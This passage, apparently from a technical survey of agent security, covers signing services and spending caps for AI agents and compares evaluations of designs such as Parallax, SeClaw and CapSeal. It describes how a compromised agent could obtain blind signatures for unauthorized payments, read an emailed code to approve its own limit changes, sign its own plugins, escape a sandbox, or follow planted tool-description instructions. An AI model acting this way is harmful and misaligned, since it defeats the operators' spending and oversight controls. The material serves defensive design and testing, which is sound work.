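An agent that submits signed commits or pays for test machines in digital money needs to use a private key that the model must not read. A signing service makes this possible, much as a credential broker does for tokens. A broker returns the result of one call, but a signing service returns signatures that others can later check and accept as evidence without contacting the service again.

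### What a signature proves

Signing keys come in pairs, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, a program usually computes its hash *H*(*m*) and then

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)).

IETF's *BLS-signature* (2026), a work in progress that describes one signature scheme, states the general principle that signing requires the secret key and checking requires only the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature σ on a message *m* by testing whether Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), σ) is true, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message.

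A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed this exact message, but not that the key's owner read it or agreed with it. If the bug-report agent can get commits signed with the maintainer's key, people who check the signatures will conclude that the maintainer vouched for the code. The agent should have its own key so that people can tell its commits from the maintainer's.

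A signature is harder to revoke than a token. The operator can tell people to stop trusting the public key, but the warning has to reach everyone who relies on it. The warning also casts doubt on the key's legitimate signatures, unless a reliable record shows when each one was made. If the signature authorized a payment on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, no bank can reverse the transfer.

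Some signatures are useful only briefly. When a user logs in to a server over SSH, the signature covers an identifier for that connection, so it cannot be used in any other. A signature on a commit, by contrast, stays valid for as long as people trust the key.

### From ssh-agent to remote signers

The program ssh-agent is an early and widely used signing service. It keeps a user's unlocked private keys in memory, and other programs can request a list of the public keys or a signature. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) describes it as deliberately simple because it holds private keys and is part of the trusted computing base.

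When a user forwards access to ssh-agent to a remote machine, an attacker who controls that machine gets full use of the keys, even though the keys never leave the user's own machine. Git also uses SSH to access remote repositories (Edge, 2022), so the attacker could push code as well as log in to servers. A user can require a confirmation for each signature, but an attacker can send a request when the user expects one. When Miller wrote, the confirmation window couldn't show which host the signature was for.

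OpenSSH 8.9 added keys that work only for chosen destinations. The check takes four steps.

1. The user adds a key to ssh-agent with a list of permitted hosts and, if desired, user names. The program that adds the key looks up each host's own public key and passes it along.
2. When the user connects to a server, the server signs the connection's identifier with its host key. The SSH client passes this signature to ssh-agent, which verifies it and records which host the connection leads to.
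3. To log in, the client sends ssh-agent the complete login request. It contains the connection's identifier, the user name and, with the new protocol, the server's host key.
4. The agent parses the request, compares it with the key's restrictions and the recorded connections, and signs only if everything matches.

An attacker on a permitted intermediate host can still use the key for the destinations allowed through that host, and can make the route look longer than it is. The attacker can't forge the final destination, because the signature covers the server's host key.

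This works because ssh-agent can read the format of login requests. Other kinds of signature don't name a destination, so Miller's restricted keys can't sign commits. Miller considered letting a forwarded key sign only Git commits, but pointed out that security would then depend entirely on trusting the machines along the route. OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent* still specifies the destination restrictions. Jin and colleagues rejected delegated signing for CapSeal's remote commands partly because forwarding restrictions are hard to enforce.

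A hardware security module keeps private keys inside itself and signs there, so an attacker who takes over the computer next to it can't copy the keys. Avalanche's *CubeSigner Remote BLS Signing* explains that validators on the Avalanche network, the computers that agree on what the blockchain contains, keep their signing key in an ordinary file by default, and describes a hardware-backed service to replace it. Cubist, which makes that service, argues in *Understanding the security of web3 remote signing* that the hardware has to do the signing as well as the storing, since an attacker could otherwise take the key from memory. Cubist adds that even this isn't enough. It has a product to sell, but the point is sound, because a module that receives only a hash can't check what the signature will authorize.

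Remote signers keep the key on another machine and provide signatures over a network. *EIP-3030* (Junge, 2020) proposed a common interface for remote signers on the Ethereum blockchain. An Ethereum validator has to sign at least once every 6.4 minutes, within a 12-second window, so a person can't approve each signature and the key can't stay in a safe. The interface has three calls, which check that the signer is running, list its keys and request a signature. Junge deliberately left out calls for creating, changing or deleting keys.

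The proposal never became a standard and now has the status "Stagnant", although several signers implemented it. Junge made the operator responsible for adding a module to catch requests to sign two conflicting blocks. Ethereum penalizes a validator that signs such blocks, and an attacker who controls the validator's software could request those signatures.

Web3Signer, a remote signer from the software company Consensys, runs the check by default. According to Consensys' *Slashing protection*, a database records each block and attestation (a vote on a block) that a validator signs, and the signer refuses any new one that conflicts with the record. Each of two conflicting blocks may look harmless alone, so a signer that kept no record would sign both. If several copies of Web3Signer load the same key, a lock on the shared database lets only one of them sign.

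These services also need protection. Web3Signer loads private keys into memory, although Consensys' *Architecture* describes a vault option for transaction keys. Sigma Prime's *Remote Signing with Web3Signer* warns that a remote signer introduces new risks and that most validators don't need one. An agent's operator has a stronger reason than most validators to accept those risks, because the program requesting signatures reads text from strangers.

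### Signing a hash without seeing the message

A service that signs any hash it receives, which engineers call blind signing, keeps the key secret but doesn't control how it is used. The hash of a 5-dollar payment to a supplier and the hash of a transfer that empties the account both look like short strings of random characters. The service can't recover the message from the hash, so it can't check the message against a policy.

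Blind signing can defeat careful rules. For example, the wallet service of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, lets operators write rules for each kind of signing request. According to Coinbase's *EVM Policies*, the rules for transactions can restrict the recipient's address or the amount. But the rules for the operation that signs a hash for an end user can't include conditions, so the operator must accept all such requests or reject them all.

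Suppose an operator restricts transactions to three suppliers' addresses but allows hash signing. An attacker who controls the agent can write a payment to a fourth address, compute its hash and request a signature on it. If the service signs the hash as supplied, without applying the supplier rule, the attacker can attach the signature to the payment and send it directly to the network.

An operator who has written no rule about hashes may also be exposed. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* says that, by default, the service rejects any request that matches no rule. Elsewhere, Coinbase's documentation gives an exception in which the service accepts an operation if no policy contains a rule for it. Under that exception, a policy that covers only transactions leaves hash signing open. An explicit rule rejecting every hash is safe in both cases.

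Rules for readable messages can also leave gaps. Coinbase's sample rule for text accepts any message that begins with "MyApp:". This prevents the agent from signing text intended for another application but permits anything after the prefix. Another sample rule checks which contract (a program on the blockchain) a structured message is meant for. Some contracts treat a signed message as permission to move tokens, so a rule that checks only the contract lets an attacker choose the recipient and the amount.

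Commit signing has a similar gap. When Git calls a program to sign a commit, it passes the author, the commit message and a hash of the project's files, but not the files themselves, so the program can't inspect the code from this data alone.

### Building the message inside the service

The service can solve this problem by writing the message itself. The agent sends a typed request, which names an operation and fills in a few defined fields, but never supplies the bytes to sign. For a payment, this takes six steps.

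1. The agent requests a payment of 50 dollars to the supplier "phone lab" for invoice 1182.
2. The service identifies the agent from the connection, not from a name in the request.
3. The service looks up the supplier's address in its own records and builds the payment message.
4. It checks the message against the policy and against its record of earlier payments.
5. It adds a nonce, which is a number used only once, and an expiry time.
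6. It records the payment and signs it. If the agent repeats the request because the reply got lost, the service returns the same signature and doesn't create a second payment.

The signed message is then

*m* = (purpose, recipient, amount, nonce, expiry).

The purpose field prevents anyone from using a signature made for one job for another. Junge's interface does this for validators by requiring each request to state what the signature is for, such as a block or an attestation.

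The nonce and expiry help only if whoever accepts the signature checks them. Ethereum numbers each sender's transactions and accepts each number once, so nobody can submit the same payment twice. But ordinary Ethereum transactions have no expiry, so an attacker who obtains a signed payment can submit it weeks later unless another transaction has used its number. The signing service can prevent this by submitting the payment itself and giving the agent only a receipt.

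Consensys' *Web3Signer REST API* describes two interfaces for transactions. The basic one signs data without encoding a transaction. Consensys recommends the other, where the caller supplies separate fields, such as the amount, and gets back a complete signed transaction. These fields make it possible to check a request, but they don't ensure that it is checked. A policy that looked only at the amount could miss a harmful request, because another field can contain code or instructions for a contract.

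For the bug-report agent, a typed request would specify a patch, a branch and a description. The service would filter the patch and apply it to a clean copy, as with the maintainer's editor, then hash the files and create the commit under the agent's name. The signature would cover the code that the service checked, much as Jing's approvals cover a script's exact bytes, but the patch would still need a review.

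### Fifty dollars a payment, two hundred a day

Suppose the bug-report agent pays outside companies to reproduce faults on hardware that the project doesn't own. The maintainer allows 50 dollars per payment and 200 dollars a day, to approved recipients only. Let *L* be the list of approved recipients and *S* the total that the service has already signed that day. The service signs a payment of *a* dollars to recipient *r* only if

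*r* ∈ *L*,  0 < *a* ≤ 50  and  *S* + *a* ≤ 200.

| Request | Already signed that day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars to the phone lab | 0 dollars | Signed |
| 50 dollars to the cloud company | 50 dollars | Signed |
| 50 dollars to the phone lab | 100 dollars | Signed |
| 50 dollars to the printer lab | 150 dollars | Signed |
| 50 dollars to the cloud company | 200 dollars | Refused, because the total would be 250 dollars |

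After the fourth payment, the service would refuse a payment of even one dollar. It would also refuse a 60-dollar payment, or a 5-dollar payment to a stranger, at any time of day.

If an attacker takes over the model component, the project can lose at most 200 dollars a day through this service, plus any network fees. The money can go only to the three approved companies, so the attacker can profit only through a connection with one of them. The cloud company is the weakest point because anyone can open an account there, and the attacker could have the agent pay the attacker's own bill. The approved entry should therefore include the project's account number. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can spend the daily allowance on useless tests, which blocks real payments until the next day.

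The outcome is much worse if the model component can edit the recipient list. The attacker can then add their own address and collect 200 dollars a day, with no supplier to ask for a refund. The daily cap still holds unless the attacker can edit that too, but one permission often covers both. At Coinbase, for instance, a single API-key permission allows policy changes, so an agent that had it could also raise the caps, leaving the wallet's balance as the only limit.

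The figure of 200 dollars also depends on how the service defines a day. PolicyLayer, a small vendor of spending controls, resets its daily limit at midnight, so an attacker could spend 200 dollars just before midnight and another 200 just after. Ripple uses a rolling window, which counts everything that left the wallet during the preceding period. With a 24-hour rolling window, no 24-hour period can contain more than 200 dollars of payments. Under either method, an attack that nobody notices for 30 days could cost about 6,000 dollars, so a monthly cap is also useful.

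The service must also handle simultaneous requests correctly. If 150 dollars have gone out and two requests for 50 arrive together, two copies of the program could each calculate that one more payment fits within the limit, and both would sign. The service must therefore check the limit and update the total in one indivisible step. Zhu and Wang require something similar for acquired resources. Their broker rechecks a single-use permit and marks it as used at the moment the action takes effect. The service should also add a payment to the total when it signs, not when the payment arrives, because the signature may be usable as soon as it leaves the service.

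### Wallet services for agents

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers agent wallets with controls close to those in the example. An operator can set caps per transaction, day, week and month, and restrict payments to approved addresses. Circle says the daily, weekly and monthly caps use rolling windows. If the operator sets no limits, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. The signing key exists as two shares, both needed to sign, and Circle's *Agent Wallets* states that the agent never sees either share.

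To reproduce the example, the maintainer should keep only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, in the wallet, because Circle's caps don't count other tokens. Each recipient list applies to only one blockchain, and on a chain without a list, the wallet can send payments within the caps to any address. The maintainer should also put only a week or two of spending money in the wallet, which limits the loss even if every rule fails.

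Token approvals are a further risk because they let another address withdraw a certain amount later without going through Circle. Circle therefore counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it. But new rules don't cancel earlier approvals, so lowering the daily cap today doesn't stop a large withdrawal that the agent approved last month.

Changing a rule requires a one-time code that Circle sends by email. Circle's *Skill*, a page of instructions for agents, lets the agent read the limits without a code but requires a human to supply one to set or reset them. The code protects the limits only if the agent can't read the mailbox that receives it. An assistant that sorts its owner's email could find the code and approve its own change.

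Polygon's wallet tool sets limits when the operator creates the wallet. According to Polygon, a command displays a web address and a six-digit code in the terminal, and the operator then opens the page, reviews the limits and enters the code. If the agent runs the command, it sees both the address and the code, so the operator should run it in a terminal the agent can't access, unless the page requires some other proof of identity.

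In Coinbase's policy examples, the value limits apply to each request separately, so a limit of 50 dollars per transfer would permit any number of 50-dollar transfers until the wallet was empty. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets also cap spending per session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. This cap limits total spending only if the agent can't start new sessions by itself.

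### Keys that approve plugins, policies and releases

Some signatures control the runtime itself. A loader may accept any plugin whose hash has a valid signature from the project's release key, which saves the operator from updating a list of hashes on every machine. A runtime may accept new policy files and software updates in the same way. If the agent can obtain such a signature, it can approve its own code:

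```
model component  →  signing service  →  signed approval  →  loader
```

The agent writes a plugin, requests an approval for its hash, and saves the plugin and the approval where the runtime looks for plugins. The loader's hash check passes because the approval is genuine. The attacker now has code running with the runtime's authority, even though the private key never left the signing service.

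Typed requests are little help with plugin approvals, because a request can have a correct name, version and hash and still refer to malicious code. A cap doesn't help either, because a single mistaken approval gives the attacker everything the plugin can reach, while a mistaken payment costs the project 50 dollars.

The release key therefore has to be in a separate service or device that neither the agent nor its commands can contact. Loading it into the agent's signing service under another name gives much weaker protection. In Junge's interface, one call lists the available keys, and the caller chooses one by putting its identifier in the signing request. If the release key were in that list, only an extra rule would stop the agent from signing with it.

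The programs that check signatures need the same separation. The loader should accept approvals only from the release key. If an updater accepted any commit signed by a project member, and the agent's commit key counted as a member's, the agent could publish an update by signing an ordinary commit. Stating the signature's purpose inside the signed message adds protection if someone later configures the wrong key.

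A small project can keep its release key on a hardware token that signs only when a person touches it. Miller warns that attackers can trick people into touching a token, as they can with confirmation windows. A maintainer who sees only a hash cannot tell what they are signing. The computer used for approvals should therefore calculate the hash from the plugin's files and show the plugin's name, version and requested permissions. This computer must also be out of the agent's reach.

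Projects that release every day may prefer an automatic service that builds and signs whatever reaches the main branch. The agent can then influence a release only through a patch that someone merges. This is safe only if the agent has no permission to merge and reviewers check the build instructions as carefully as the program.

Withdrawing a mistaken approval is slow because every machine with a copy will keep accepting it until notified of the withdrawal. An expiry date limits the delay, but it can stop a legitimate runtime from loading its plugins if nobody renews the approval in time. An attacker may also present an old, genuine approval for a version with a known security hole. To block this, the loader can record the newest version it has accepted somewhere the agent can't change, and refuse anything older.

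## How these designs have been tested and what they cost

Any test of these boundaries needs harmful requests, and a well-trained model may refuse to produce them. Fokou ran into this problem when testing Parallax. In trial runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B faced every category of attack, and no attack succeeded, even with Parallax's checks switched off. The trials gave no evidence about Parallax, because the models' own training stopped the attacks first. In a brief manual test, a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files.

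Fokou therefore took the model out of the test. A program writes harmful tool calls and passes them straight to Shield, as an attacker with full control of the model's output could. Fokou calls this method assume-compromise evaluation, and it rests on the same assumption as capability separation.

Refusals also depend on how a test presents the request. Jing instructed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to seek approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 actions five times. Together they let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks. That measure is strict because it counts a request for approval as permission, assuming an unattended agent would approve itself. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, a model's five answers all agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

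### Parallax's 280 attacks

The Parallax test suite contains 280 harmful tool calls in nine categories, including disguised commands, chained tool calls and attempts to interfere with Shield. All 280 ran with Shield off. Fokou then tested two settings.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

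At maximum security, the trained classifier examines every type of action. By default, it skips seven types, such as writing files and sending email, and the second language model judges those instead. The classifier learned from prompt-injection text rather than tool calls, and it caused 14 of the 18 false alarms by mistaking ordinary file contents and emails for attacks. The second language model caused the other four, which Fokou attributes to random variation between runs, so the default setting could produce them too. Even if the 50 actions were a random sample, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

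In the paper's breakdown by stage, the written rules stopped 43 attacks, the pattern matcher and classifier 163, the second language model 73 and a person one. These add up to 280, but the default setting blocked only 277. The breakdown therefore fits only the maximum-security run, although the paper doesn't label it. Fokou uses it to argue that Parallax remains safe with only the first two stages, which stopped 73.6% of the attacks. But 74 attacks got past those stages even in the maximum-security run, and more probably would in the default setting, where the classifier checks fewer actions.

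Parallax scored lower at first. Early tests showed that no rule protected credential files or the system's list of accounts, among other gaps. Fokou added rules for these gaps and 17 new attack patterns, then reported the improved results, apparently on the same suite. The final score therefore mainly shows how Parallax handles attacks its designer had already seen. New attacks from someone who hadn't worked on the rules would give a fairer estimate.

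The suite also tests Shield's decisions much more than the boundary between the two processes. The test program sends its calls directly to Shield, on the engine's side, bypassing the agent process and its sandbox. The 98.9% result would therefore be the same if both processes were merged into one. The test program also simulated the user at the approval stage and always gave the correct answer, so the results don't show how a tired user would respond.

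### Adding one protection at a time

Jing tested eight variants of one system, so the results show what some of the parts contribute. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised attacks, 31 that tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 that break something the gate needs, such as its policy file, to test whether the gate then refuses to act. Jing kept the same cases throughout but repaired the system when they exposed faults.

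Five of the disguised attacks could never have run, because the shell doesn't recognize them as commands. The main comparison uses the other 117.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full architecture without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check of each script's exact bytes | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

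The sandbox accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. The gate missed attacks that used shortened file names, links, or Python's own file functions, but a sandbox can restrict where a program writes, whatever file name it uses. The byte check doesn't change these figures because it addresses attacks that alter something after approval. It raised the share of those attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

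The 7.7%, however, comes from a program that imitates the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks in the real sandbox. In the 66 runs that could test it, five attacks had an effect, or 7.6%. The rates are close only by coincidence, because none of the five successes the program had predicted among the 94 actually occurred. Three of the five effective attacks deleted files inside the workspace, and leftover test files made the evidence for a fourth unreliable. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file on another drive, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the drive that held the workspace.

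Better evidence comes from running the same attacks with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 usable pairs, the attack ran without the sandbox but failed with it. No attack ran only when the sandbox was on.

The benchmark also exposed four defects that design review had missed. Two were the swapped scripts and reusable approvals that led to the current approval rules. The third lost log entries when several programs wrote at once, about 10% of them with two writers and 31% with eight. The fourth was a programming error that made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a refusal, which made the system look stricter and would have raised its score on a benchmark made up only of attacks.

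### What the comparison systems reveal

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks with scripted plans, so no model chose the actions. The plans included registering new tools, starting child processes and restoring saved states. All 33 tasks passed. The runtime carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorized, and wrongly refused none of 119 permitted attempts.

The first count covers only effects that happened, so it doesn't show how many forbidden ones the runtime stopped. A simple tool wrapper without the runtime's checks performed 20 unauthorized effects on the same plans, which gives a rough idea. Zhang also removed parts of Agent libOS one at a time. Removing the separation between processes' stored objects led to two unauthorized effects, and removing the rule that narrows a child's permissions led to one. Removing the approval check at the point of action led to none, so either another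 check covers the same cases or the tasks barely exercise this one.

A real model then completed 12 runs across four kinds of work, some with hostile instructions planted in the material. All 12 were safe and did what the task required. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. Zhang doesn't generalize beyond the configuration tested.

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with prompts that asked the agent to reveal an API key. The comparison systems, which gave the agent the key, leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. This follows almost directly from the design, since a CapSeal agent has no key to reveal, but it confirms that the broker didn't return the key by mistake. The other security tests can't show that CapSeal helps, because no system, including those without a broker, leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorized request.

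Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with a tool server they wrote to steal SSH private keys. They ran the server in three configurations. With no restrictions, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't open the key file.

The researchers also assessed 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound contained attacks that needed files, commands or addresses outside a server's manifest. It didn't stop a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different tool, because every call was permitted. The researchers wrote ten of the 14 manifests by hand, knowing the servers were unsafe, so the results show that AgentBound enforces a good manifest but don't show whether an ordinary reviewer would write one.

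### Attacks on existing assistants

Niu and colleagues tested three existing platforms rather than a new design, although one of the researchers works at NVIDIA, which develops NemoClaw. Their benchmark has 406 tasks, each run in a fresh container with the platform's real program, including its loaders. Credentials in the container contain unique marker strings. A checking program searches nine output channels for these strings. It also checks for lasting changes to memory and for planted instructions that the agent followed. The benchmark's attacks can fail because the model refuses, unlike the injected calls used on Parallax.

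Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 53.5% of tasks on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. Running the tool executor in a separate process, as NemoClaw does, therefore lowered the rate by only 1.8 percentage points. Niu and colleagues conclude that coarse separation helps little unless each operation is also checked. Their results suggest that splitting the program is not enough on its own, but they don't count against designs such as Parallax, which add those checks.

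Malicious plugins are the clearest test of a loader. The ones that always worked on the other two platforms never worked on SeClaw, because SeClaw doesn't load native plugins bundled with skills, not because it is better at detecting malicious ones.

Hardening can also help one model and harm another. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the overall attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of attacks that plant instructions in documents rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute this rise to SeClaw's structured messages, which have required fields. Gemini had left credentials out of free text but put them into the fields. A test that injects tool calls would not detect this effect, so designers also need tests with live models.

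### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Design tested | Who chose the attacks | What the attacker controls | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallax | Its designer | Individual tool calls | Shield lets a harmful call run |
| Jing's architecture | Its designer | Commands, structured requests and scripts | The gate allows the action or asks a person, and no later check stops it |
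| Agent libOS | Its designer | Scripted plans, including new tools | An unauthorized effect occurs |
| CapSeal | Its designers | The agent's prompt | A key leaks or an unauthorized request succeeds |
| AgentBound | Its designers, partly from public collections | A tool server | The attack achieves its harmful effect |
| OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw | Outside researchers | Skills, plugins, documents and other inputs | A secret leaks, or planted content takes effect |

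The same behaviour can score differently in two of these tests. If a system asks a person about a harmful action, Jing counts the request as a successful attack, whereas Fokou simulates a person who refuses, so it counts the attack as blocked. The mix of attacks also affects the score. Adding 100 variants of an attack that Parallax already catches would raise its default score from 98.9% to 99.2% without improving security.

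The percentages also don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail, because a fixed rule treats the same command the same way every time. An attacker who finds one command that gets through can keep using it. A description of the attacks that succeeded is therefore more useful to an operator than their share of the total. One of the three that got past Parallax's default setting was `env`, which prints environment variables. The second language model had classed it as harmless reading, but on many machines those variables contain keys.

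All of these evaluations used fixed lists of attacks rather than adaptive attacks, in which the tester studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Parallax is a good candidate for adaptive testing because its source code is public and a language model decides the difficult cases. A tester could run a private copy, reword a harmful web request thousands of times and report how many attempts the first success took. An independent team could also rerun the published suites for most of these designs to check the arithmetic and set-up, but it would learn more by keeping the test program and writing new attacks.

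### Attempting the three forbidden operations

The reachability requirement is that the model component can't load code, manage the runtime or read a key. This is narrower than what any of these scores measure. The plugin and SSH-key tests come close, but their attacker is third-party code. A direct test would replace the model component with a test program that has the same account, sandbox, environment variables and message channel. The program would then try all three operations using harmless decoys.

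| Attempt | Decoy | Sign that the boundary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Load code | A plugin that only creates a marker file | The marker file exists after a restart |
| Use the administration port | A change to a setting that affects nothing | The setting has changed |
| Read a key | A worthless key, stored where the real one would be | The key's text appears in anything the test program receives |

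The tester should make each attempt twice, once directly from the process and once through requests that the executor accepts. For the bug-report agent, indirect attempts would include writing to the plugin directory, adding a line to the Makefile before calling `make`, and asking the broker to send a credential to a different host. Testing only direct attempts would miss failures in which every step is permitted.

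Each attempted attack also needs a control run with the boundary removed, where it should succeed. Otherwise, a mistake in the test can look like a working defence. In early runs of Jing's sandbox tests, some attacks never reached the agent and one script never started, which at first gave plausible but wrong results. The tester should check for the attack's effect and not rely on the reply. When the attack on the second drive deleted the decoy, the system reported neither an error nor a refusal.

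Control runs can be dangerous, so they are best done on a disposable machine. With the sandbox off, two of the attacks in that study reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected file. A check after each case detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and repeated the runs with stricter exclusions.

Passing the test shows only that the attempted routes are closed. An update or a new start-up script can open a new one, so an operator should repeat the test after every change to the runtime or its configuration.

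### Delay, false alarms and lost features

| Mechanism | Added delay |
|---|---|
| CapSeal's broker | 0.15 milliseconds per web request, 0.21 per remote command |
| AgentBound's sandbox | 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds per operation, plus about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at start-up |
| Parallax's written rules | Less than 1 millisecond |
| Parallax's pattern matcher and classifier | 1.9 seconds (median) |
| Parallax's second language model | 2.1 seconds (median) |

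Enforcing a fixed limit takes very little time, while judging whether an action is harmful can take seconds. If 20 of the bug-report agent's actions reached Parallax's classifier, the checks would add about 39 seconds to the job. Fokou attributes most of this delay to how the program connects to the classifier and expects a planned change to bring it below 50 milliseconds. Fokou also says the written rules should settle most legitimate actions without the classifier, but the paper gives timings only for attacks.

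CapSeal nearly doubled the time for a web request, from 0.16 to 0.31 milliseconds, in a test with a local server. A request across the internet takes far longer, so the added delay would be a smaller share of the total. Jin and colleagues also found CapSeal faster than two other mediated systems, but they had reconstructed both from public descriptions.

The gate in Jing's system searches its log for approvals, so it can slow down as the log grows. At 50,000 entries, which a deployment making a few hundred decisions a day would reach within a month or two, it initially took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. An attacker could slow the gate down by repeatedly presenting old approvals.

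False alarms probably inconvenience users more than these delays. The sandboxed version of Jing's system refused 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks, but five of these refusals came from an error in the imitation sandbox. The other six, or 11.1% of the tasks, were refused because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of directories the agent could write to. An operator could prevent many such refusals by giving both the same list.

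Even a modest rate of false refusals can disrupt a long job. If every action had an independent 11.1% chance of being falsely refused, only 31% of ten-action jobs would finish without a false refusal. At the 36% rate of Parallax's maximum-security setting, about 1% would. In practice, false refusals cluster in certain kinds of action, so some jobs would have few interruptions while others could barely proceed. Fokou acknowledges that users may respond by turning the protection off.

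Zhang used 15 pairs of runs to compare showing the model all the tools from the start with showing it a short list that it could extend. The short list reduced the text sent to the model by 32% but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6. Every run produced the required result.

Some drawbacks come from features a design leaves out. SeClaw's users go without bundled plugins, and L3M's agents solved fewer tasks without a shell.
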